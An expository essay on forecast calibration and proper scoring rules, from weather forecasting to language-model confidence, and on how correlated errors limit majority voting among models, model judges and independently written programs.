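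A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. It should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on for every figure the forecaster uses. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) puts this in symbols. If $X$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecasts are calibrated when

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = x$$

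for every value $x$. The definition applies to a set of forecasts, not to a single day.

Suppose it rains on 30 of the next 100 days in some town, and three people forecast the chance of rain each day. Ada says 30% every day. Ben says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of them. Cleo sorts the days as Ben does, but says 100% where he says 90% and 0% where he says 15%.

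Ada and Ben are both calibrated, but Ada's forecasts are nearly useless, because anyone could get the same number from old weather records. Ben's forecasts are *sharper*, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. Cleo's are even sharper, but she is not calibrated, since it rains on 15% of the days when she rules out rain.

If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, Ben and Cleo are equally accurate. Both are right on the same 86 days, and Ada is right on 70. A roofer deciding whether to strip the tiles off a house would still be much better off with Ben's forecasts, because a 15% risk of rain may be enough reason to wait. Forecasters therefore usually aim for the sharpest forecasts they can make while staying calibrated. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) takes this goal from earlier statisticians.

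### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that existing grading systems tempted forecasters to announce whatever would score well instead of what they believed. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), then averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

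Ada said 30% on all 100 days. On the 30 wet days she was off by 0.7, which squared is 0.49, and on the 70 dry days she was off by 0.3, which squared is 0.09. Her score is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.49 + 70 \times 0.09}{100} = 0.21$$

(Brier also added the squared error for "no rain", which doubles the result. His paper therefore gives 0.42 for the same kind of forecast.)

| Forecaster | Days right | Calibrated | Brier score |
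|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70 | yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 86 | yes | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 86 | no | 0.14 |

The score combines calibration with the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, use a formula that separates them:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{variance} - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration}$$

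The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which depends only on how often it rains. Resolution measures how much the frequency of rain differs between the groups of days that a forecaster distinguishes. Ada has only one group, so her resolution is zero. Ben and Cleo have the same two groups and the same resolution, 0.09. Cleo's false certainty adds a penalty of 0.02.

To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$ but announces $q$. The score she should expect is

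$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. If she believes the chance of rain is 30% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. Saying 50% raises it to 0.25, and saying 0% raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a score *proper* when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

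If the score were the average absolute difference, without squaring, a forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 30% and a better score of 0.30 for saying 0%. She would do best to say 0% whenever she believed the chance was below one half. Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

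### How calibrated weather forecasters are

Forecasters were not always well calibrated. Brier's paper includes 85 early rain forecasts, and when the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale he was using.

Public forecasts in the United States began to include rain probabilities in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed results from forecasters across the country and found that they could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

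Recent forecasts can be very well calibrated. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) describes a program made at The Weather Company that combines six one-hour rain forecasts into one forecast for the whole period. Hamill tested it on 228 days of 2025 that were not in its training data. When it gave a 90% chance of at least a quarter of a millimetre of rain, twelve hours ahead, that much fell about 90% of the time. It was less well calibrated for heavy rain two days ahead, where its probabilities were too low. When it gave an 80% chance of at least 10 millimetres, that much fell 88% of the time.

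Hamill compared this program with a simpler method that treats the six hours as unrelated. If each hour has a 30% chance of rain and the hours are unrelated, the chance of rain at some point in the six is 88%. But wet hours tend to come together, and if they always did, the chance would be only 30%. Because the simpler method ignored this, it was overconfident, and its 90% forecasts came true only 77% of the time. It was almost as good as the new program at ranking occasions from least to most likely to be wet, so it resembled Cleo more than Ada.

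Three features of weather forecasting help to explain this record. First, forecasters make a great many forecasts of the same kind. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) collected almost 13 million from three providers in two years. Second, the outcome is known within a day or so. Third, people score the forecasts publicly. The US Weather Prediction Center, for example, publishes monthly Brier scores for its rain forecasts. Forecasters can then use the results to adjust their methods. A NOAA (2026) presentation describes how the American national forecast blends many weather models after adjusting each one for its recent errors.

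### Forecasts that overstated rain

The Weather Channel also made many forecasts and could check them the next day, yet some of its probabilities were badly wrong. Bickel and Kim recorded about 169,000 forecasts from its website for 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. Probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated for forecasts of the same day or the next. But when the website gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts gave an average 23% chance of rain, and it rained 18% of the time. The overestimate was larger in the warmer half of the year.

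Bickel and Kim point to the company's software rather than deliberate exaggeration, which would be a natural suspicion because a surprise dry day annoys people less than a surprise wet one. The company's forecasters changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of setting the probability directly. A program then made the smallest change to the numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the program apparently treated all of them much the same.

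Forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, had a different fault. They often gave 0% or 60% and hardly ever 50%. Their Brier scores were worse than a forecaster would have got by giving the long-run average every day, as Ada did. Forecasting nine days ahead is difficult, but a forecaster who knows little can stay calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities.

By 2008–2010, according to Bickel and colleagues, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were still about three percentage points too high in the cooler months but less than one point too high in the warmer ones. The National Weather Service's forecasts were two to three points too low, though part of that may be because the Service seldom displayed a 10% chance and the researchers counted a missing figure as zero.

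Prompt feedback makes calibration possible but does not guarantee it. Someone also has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes and be willing and able to change how the forecasts are made. Millions of people used the Weather Channel's forecasts anyway, which is some evidence that people don't choose forecasters for their calibration.

### What people think "30%" means

Many people who rely on rain probabilities also misunderstand them. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what the phrase means. The standard meaning is that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of respondents chose this in New York, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in those four cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow, and others thought it would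 rain in 30% of the area. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Psychologist Susan Joslyn described the same confusion about time and area in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecasts more than the public, because a bare percentage leaves out the *reference class*, the set of cases it is a percentage of. They argue that forecasters should state the reference class.

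The misunderstanding seems to do little harm to everyday decisions. The researchers asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for people to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast said 56% on average, those who thought the percentage referred to time said 54%, and those who thought it referred to area said 51%. People can learn from experience that 20% days are usually dry and 80% days usually wet without being able to define either number. This works only if the numbers keep the same meaning from day to day, which calibration ensures.

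### Machine-learned weather forecasts

Modern forecasters get most of their probabilities from an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain in a place, the raw estimate of the chance of rain there is 30%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used ensembles since 1992, with a model that solves physical equations for the atmosphere.

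Machine-learned models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The first ones were trained to minimise the average squared error of a single forecast, which made their forecasts too smooth. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, forecasting a blurred storm over both areas gives a smaller expected squared error than forecasting a sharp storm over one of them, even though the blurred storm will not happen. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that this smoothing also made the members of an ensemble too alike, so the ensemble's probabilities did not match reality.

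Developers solved this in two ways. GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a possible future state of the weather. Different noise gives a different forecast. ECMWF trains its own system, AIFS ENS, directly on a proper score, the *continuous ranked probability score*. For a quantity such as temperature, this score adds up the Brier scores for the forecast chance of staying below 10 degrees, below 11 degrees, and so on for every possible threshold. During training, the program makes two forecasts at a time. It scores well if they are close to what happened, but worse if they are more alike than the uncertainty justifies.

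Meteorologists could judge these new models with their existing scores. In ECMWF's tests, AIFS ENS beat the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% on some measures. It did better on temperature near the ground but worse on wind speed 10 metres up. For several quantities higher in the atmosphere, its forecasts differed too much from one another, which made it underconfident there.

Outside researchers confirmed the weakness in wind. Kocsis and Baran compared the two systems at more than 9,000 weather stations from July to November 2025, and the physics-based one was substantially better at every forecast range up to 15 days. A standard statistical correction based on recent errors removed most of the difference. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) reports that GenCast's seasonal temperature forecasts were overconfident when run on the assumption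 that unusual ocean conditions would persist. With realistic ocean conditions, its probabilities were very reliable, more so than those of ECMWF's physics-based seasonal system.

Good average scores are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting extremes, because there are few extremes to check. When Storm Hans hit the Alps in April 2025, one place received 446 millimetres of rain in a day. Both of ECMWF's ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event, but both forecast too little rain. The machine-learned ensemble underestimated it more, and its coarser grid is a likely reason.

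ECMWF (2025) put AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts per run, into regular service alongside its physics-based system on 1 July 2025. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced the first version with a second and stopped running several experimental models from other developers. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), announced on 4 December, extends the approach to experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF also runs the *AI Weather Quest*, a public contest for such long-range forecasts, with rankings every season.

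One of the world's most respected forecasting services therefore adopted a machine-learned model within a few years, although nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its forecasts. Existing agreement on how to grade forecasts helped make this possible.

### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model produces two numbers that people might call its confidence. One is the probability it computes for each token. The other is the number it states in its text, as in "I am 90% sure". The model writes that sentence the way it writes any other, so the "90" doesn't have to match any probability it computes.

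Token probabilities are hard to read as confidence in a fact, because a model can state the same fact in many ways. A model might split its probability evenly between "Queens" and "New York City" as Richard Feynman's birthplace. Each answer would then get only 50%, even though both place his birth in New York City. Researchers avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. They can then compare the probabilities the model gives to letters with how often letters given those probabilities are correct.

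In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on such questions if the format was right. When models proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, the probability they gave to "true" was also informative. Models trained to predict whether they would know the answer to a question predicted well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

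OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that later training can worsen calibration. On part of a large multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its actual success rate was under one percentage point after the first stage of training. The gap grew to about seven points after the further training that turned the model into a chatbot.

Weather forecasting helps explain this pattern. In the first stage of training, the model gives probabilities for the next token, and the training program immediately grades them with a proper score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual token. This happens trillions of times, so the model gets faster and more plentiful feedback than any weather forecaster has had. But the feedback is about which words come next in a text, so the model learns calibrated probabilities about texts. These are calibrated about facts only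 as far as the texts are accurate. Later training mostly rewards whole answers that people or other programs prefer, and such a reward need not be proper, because a rater may prefer a confident answer to a doubtful one.

Some of the damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which spreads a model's probabilities more evenly, largely restored its calibration after such training. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so the model could still tell likely answers from unlikely ones and, like Cleo, was only overconfident.

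Chatbot users usually see only the model's words, not its token probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues reported in 2023 that when models stated their confidence, the figures were mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, and too high. Katherine Tian and colleagues found the same year that several chatbots' stated confidence was still better calibrated than their token probabilities, so later training had not destroyed all useful information about uncertainty.

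Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions published in January 2025, required models to give a confidence with every answer. The models tested at its launch got fewer than one question in ten right, and their stated confidence was typically more than 70 percentage points too high. However, the exam included only questions that leading models had failed, and even a calibrated forecaster would look overconfident if graded only on the days when the forecast was wrong. The result shows that the models' confidence did not reflect how hard these questions were, but it does not measure their calibration in ordinary use.

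For the newest models, the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience are indirect evidence of overconfidence, since they measure whether a model answers, not the percentage confidence it states. The rates differ widely between models of the same generation, which suggests that overconfidence also varies greatly.

### Language models as forecasters

Asking language models to predict future events gives the fairest comparison with weather forecasters. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, regularly asks models for the probability of events such as a change in an economic figure or a particular election result. Nobody knows the answers when the models reply, so the models cannot have memorised them. The institute grades the replies with the Brier score once the outcomes are known.

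It puts the same kind of questions to *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In October 2025, after an adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute calculated that if models kept improving at the same pace, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

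The 2025 comparison is probably out of date. Models have learned far more facts since then, and the superforecasters' lead of 0.02 is not large. But knowing more facts is different from judging uncertain events well, and their remaining lead may be harder to close than a trend line suggests.

These scores are not comparable with those for rain. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% gets 0.0475 without any skill, which is better than Ben's 0.12. Brier scores can rank forecasters fairly only if the forecasters answer the same questions or someone adjusts for differences between the questions, as the institute does.

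### Why most chatbot answers go ungraded

ForecastBench works because the answer to each question becomes known on a set date. Most questions to chatbots have no such date. Someone who asks which of two treatments suits a condition, or what a contract clause means, may act on the answer and never learn whether it was right. Even if the person finds out, the company that made the model usually doesn't. Companies collect ratings from users, but a user who doesn't know the right answer can only rate how good the reply sounds.

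The questions put to a chatbot also vary far more than the weather does. A 90% chance of rain tomorrow refers to the many days like tomorrow. When a chatbot's answer about a contract clause comes with 90% confidence, it is unclear whether to group it with all its answers about contracts, all its answers given at 90%, or some narrower set. A model could be calibrated across all its answers even if its stated confidence is far too high on law and too low on cookery.

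An organisation that checks a random sample of its model's answers could create the missing feedback by also asking the model to state its confidence in each one. To establish that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, give or take three percentage points, it would need to check about 400 answers at that confidence level, and as many again for each other level and each kind of question. Hamill's test had millions of data points for many of its probabilities, and radar and rain gauges checked them all automatically, whereas a lawyer takes weeks to check 400 answers about contracts.

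## Independent errors, when repetition and voting help

Someone who cannot pay a lawyer to check 400 answers may instead ask a chatbot each question several times, or ask several chatbots, and trust the most common answer. This works well only if the repeated attempts, or the different chatbots, make their mistakes on different questions.

*Independent* errors coincide only by chance. If one tool is wrong on 10% of questions, another is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent, then both are wrong on 0.5% of questions (10% of 5%). Errors are *correlated* when they tend to occur on the same cases.

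### What a majority gains

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is right in both cases, or 97.2% of the time, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five advisers it falls to 0.9%, and with nine to 0.1%.

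The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the general result, now called the *Condorcet jury theorem*, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent. If $p$ is above one half, a majority vote among three or more people is right more often than a single voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, because the share of correct votes settles toward $p$. If $p$ is only 51%, a large enough crowd will almost certainly give the right answer slightly more than half its votes.

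If $p$ is below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and the majority of a large crowd of them is almost certainly wrong.

### What correlation takes away

If three advisers always make the same mistakes, their majority is right as often as any one of them. Most real groups fall between making identical errors and making independent ones, and a simple formula shows how much their votes are worth.

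Let $r$ be the correlation between any two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the voters are always wrong together. The calculation follows the one for the Monte Carlo error bar. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared deviation of one vote, the squared deviation of the total of $N$ votes averages $N\sigma^2$ from the votes themselves plus $N(N-1)r\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the figure for the average vote:

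$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(N-1)r)}{N}$$

With independent voters it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The correlated group is therefore as informative as a smaller group of independent voters, and the size of that smaller group is the *effective number of votes*:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Nine voters with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent voters (9/4.52). Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which here is about 2.3.

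The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for majorities, because different patterns of shared error can produce the same $r$. The table assumes a simple pattern in which all the voters copy one voter on a random 44% of questions and answer independently on the rest. Each voter is right 90% of the time.

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent | Majority wrong, $r=0.44$ | Effective votes, $r=0.44$ |
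|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2.0 |

The majority will still be wrong 4.4% of the time however many voters join, because voting can't remove an error that all the voters share. In the same way, running a simulation more times doesn't remove its bias.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers had long used duplicate hardware this way, and they hoped that separately written programs would also fail independently.

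People were relying on the idea before anyone had tested it properly. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used a similar system for signals around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the lights red. According to one proposal, even mail-order software from hobbyists would be adequate if there were enough versions.

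*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first rigorous test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

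Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if their errors were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Using students from two universities did not prevent this, since all the shared faults the researchers had found by then involved students from both. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Several overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

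Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they said only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

The students did not copy from one another, so why did their programs fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an answer. Suppose that for each input $x$, a share $\theta(x)$ of all programmers would write a program that gets it wrong. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

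$$\text{average of } \theta^2 = (\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely true. So programs written by people who never meet will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The effect can be very large. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program has a 30% chance of failing on any of the others. One program then fails on 0.3% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 9 inputs in a million, but they actually both fail on 900. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.216% of inputs, so it removes only 28% of a single program's failures.

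If each program instead has a 60% chance of failing on a hard input, a single program fails on 0.6% of inputs and a majority of three on 0.648%. Voting now increases the failure rate, because most programmers get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the minority of experts who get them right.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case they thought realistic, in which an average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold.

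The Miller–Rabin primality test has no such hard inputs, which is why repeating it works so well.

### Asking one model again

People who want a second opinion from a language model may ask the same model again, ask a different model, or consult different evidence.

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed *self-consistency*, in which a model works through a problem several times with random sampling on and the most common final answer is chosen. This helped the models of the time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it as a baseline in tests of small, older models. On four sets of questions, it raised average accuracy from 48.6% for a single step-by-step attempt to 53.2%. The gain was more than six percentage points on school mathematics but less than one point on much harder competition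 problems, where the models were right only about one time in eight.

This difference is to be expected, because repetition corrects only errors that vary randomly between attempts. If a model gets a sum right in 40% of attempts and scatters the rest over many different wrong answers, the right answer will win nearly every vote. But if it is right in 30% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 50%, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

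On simple judgments, models may make almost no random errors for voting to correct. Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The models judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, whether a worked solution to a mathematics problem or a program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three times with random sampling. A vote among a model's three random attempts was hardly better than a single attempt.

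Li and Hai also estimated a *latent correlation*, which describes how closely two sets of hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes go together. For repeated attempts by one model, the median was 1.00, which means that the attempts were practically copies. (Latent correlations are generally higher than correlations between the errors themselves, so they do not belong in the formula for effective votes.)

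### Asking different models

Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families. Answers from these models are much less alike than one model's repeated answers, but far from independent. In a simplified version of the researchers' statistical model, if each voter is right 80% of the time, a group of any size still makes 21% to 90% as many errors as a single voter. The figure depends on which measured correlation applies.

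*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models' mistakes. It compares models in pairs, using existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and counting only the questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

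Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes it harder to build a reliable panel by picking the best model from each company, which is the obvious approach.

Kim and colleagues mention evidence that different models develop similar internal representations, which may partly explain why better models make more similar mistakes. The questions may also contribute. A weak model gets many easy questions wrong, and its mistakes are fairly haphazard. Strong models get those right and are all left with the same questions, the ones with a very tempting wrong option. If an answer key is wrong, all the good models will appear to make the same mistake. So the test itself may account for some of the 60%.

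By contrast, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that programs by stronger models had more distinctive failures, while those by weaker models tended to fail on the same test cases. The two results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong choices from a short list, whereas Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same inputs, and a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. For now, it seems unsafe to assume that better models' errors are either more or less independent in general.

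### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested voting directly. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law from memory alone.

| | Share right |
|---|---|
| Average of the fifteen models | 74.6% |
| Vote of all fifteen | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
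| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is too harsh. The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of that possible gain was lost because the models' errors were not independent. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

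The 98.4% is weak evidence for another conclusion the paper draws from it, that the models collectively know the answer and voting fails to extract it. If fifteen people who knew nothing about law guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions. Some of the correct minority answers may have come from knowledge, but we can't tell how many from the 98.4%.

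The hardest questions are good examples of inputs that are hard for every model. Some were about a particular official document that the models had not been given, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and all fifteen models missed them. At least one question was faulty. A sixteenth model from another company would probably have made the same mistakes.

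### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to mark the work of another. This is a form of voting, and it fails when both models believe the same falsehood, because the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. They underrated stronger models, because a judge cannot recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

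Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. A correlation of only 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. If the weaker model is wrong whenever the better one is, it reaches 5%, and the weaker model catches none of the better model's errors.

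The researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 downloadable models on true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A correlation of 0.44 would produce that result.

A judge that is given an expert's answer has a much easier task, because it can grade by comparison instead of relying on its own knowledge of the law. Manrique and colleagues used such judges for their written questions, and the judges ranked the models much as legal experts did when they did not know which model wrote each answer.

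### Where voting has helped

Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents in which a language model writes and tests code by itself. Agents from five systems wrote programs in three languages from the specification the students had used. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million more.

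The failures were again correlated. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the possible groups of three.

The average does not show that voting removed nearly all the unusual faults but left one that many programs shared. One bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound partners could outvote it. Many of the other faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle around three points but instead drew the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. When two of the three programs in a group made this mistake, voting could not remove it, and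 the group failed on about 419 cases.

Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a broader test, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Programs that had passed a basic check were fully correct 88% of the time by the researchers' measure, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent errors would have given. When all five programs came from one model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the programming language made some difference, but changing the instructions made almost none.

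It may be possible to choose better panels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests. They measured how much smaller two models' replies became when compressed together, after adjusting for length and for which characters appeared. Replies built in similar ways compress well together. The measure doesn't require right answers, so someone can apply it before testing the models.

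In September 2026 the two researchers reported that panels of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. The diverse panels also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6, and had no majority on the rest. The reduction in wrong answers, about a tenth, is modest, but it doesn't require a larger panel.

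A simple majority may also be the wrong rule. If accepting a bad program is much worse than rejecting a good one, a careful user could require approval from all five judges. Li and Hai compared such rules on items they had not used to set the rules. Majority voting scored 60.3 on their scale of expected harm. The score fell to 52.5 when they chose the required number of approvals based on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and to 50.8 when they also allowed for correlation between the judges. Most of the improvement came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, as a radiologist does when choosing a cut-off.

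Another alternative to counting votes is to examine the reasoning behind them. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the step where several models' reasoning diverges and asks another model to judge that step. It was right about three percentage points more often than a majority vote. On competition problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, it picked the right answer 82% of the time.

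All these results concern models that answered separately or exchanged arguments under controlled conditions. Models that work together as agents also read one another's output, and Tieman and Markou suggest that shared biases could then compound.

### Consulting different evidence

A person who doubts a newspaper report gains little by buying a second copy, and not much more by buying another paper that used the same news agency. Finding someone who saw the event would help more. Similarly, checking one model's answer against another's adds little if both learned from much the same text.

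*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar point about software security, where one model may write a program, another review it and a third attack it. Buying the three models from different companies does little to reduce the overlap in their training text. A tool that works differently, such as a program that checks code by fixed rules, does not share the models' blind spots for the faults it covers. Doctors follow up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy for the same reason.

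For the Colombian question about the 2024 ruling, the different evidence would be the ruling itself. One person who looked it up could reasonably overrule all fifteen models. Letting the models search for it might also work, but two models that find the same web page will share its mistakes, and both could repeat the April Fool's joke about microscopic bees. Manrique and colleagues also cite an earlier study of commercial legal research tools that answered from retrieved documents and were still wrong 17–33% of the time. A model that looks something up can choose the wrong document or misread the right one, but these errors may differ from those it makes from memory.

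### What "we asked several models" would need behind it

Suppose a company wants to trust an answer whenever two models agree on it. It could take 400 of its own yes-or-no questions, have an expert answer them, and count the results like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 352 | 8 |
| First model wrong | 28 | 12 |

The first model is wrong on 40 questions (10%) and the second on 20 (5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about two. They are both wrong on 12, six times as many. Ghanem proposes measuring a pair's independence with a ratio of this kind, where 1 means that they fail together no more often than chance would predict. For Knight and Leveson's students, the corresponding ratio was about ten.

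The company cares most about the error rate when the models agree. They agree on 364 answers, of which 12 are wrong, or 3.3%. That is lower than the second model's overall error rate of 5%, but far higher than the 0.6% expected if the models' errors were independent. Twelve is a small count, and another sample of 400 could easily have had seven or eighteen such errors.

Like any error rate, these figures hold only for one kind of question and for the current versions of both models. The company should also record whether the models saw each other's answers or used the same sources, because either could make them agree even when they are wrong.

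Some shared errors can be detected without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share at least one mistake. The method misses the more worrying case, in which both models consistently reject the truth and accept the falsehood, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

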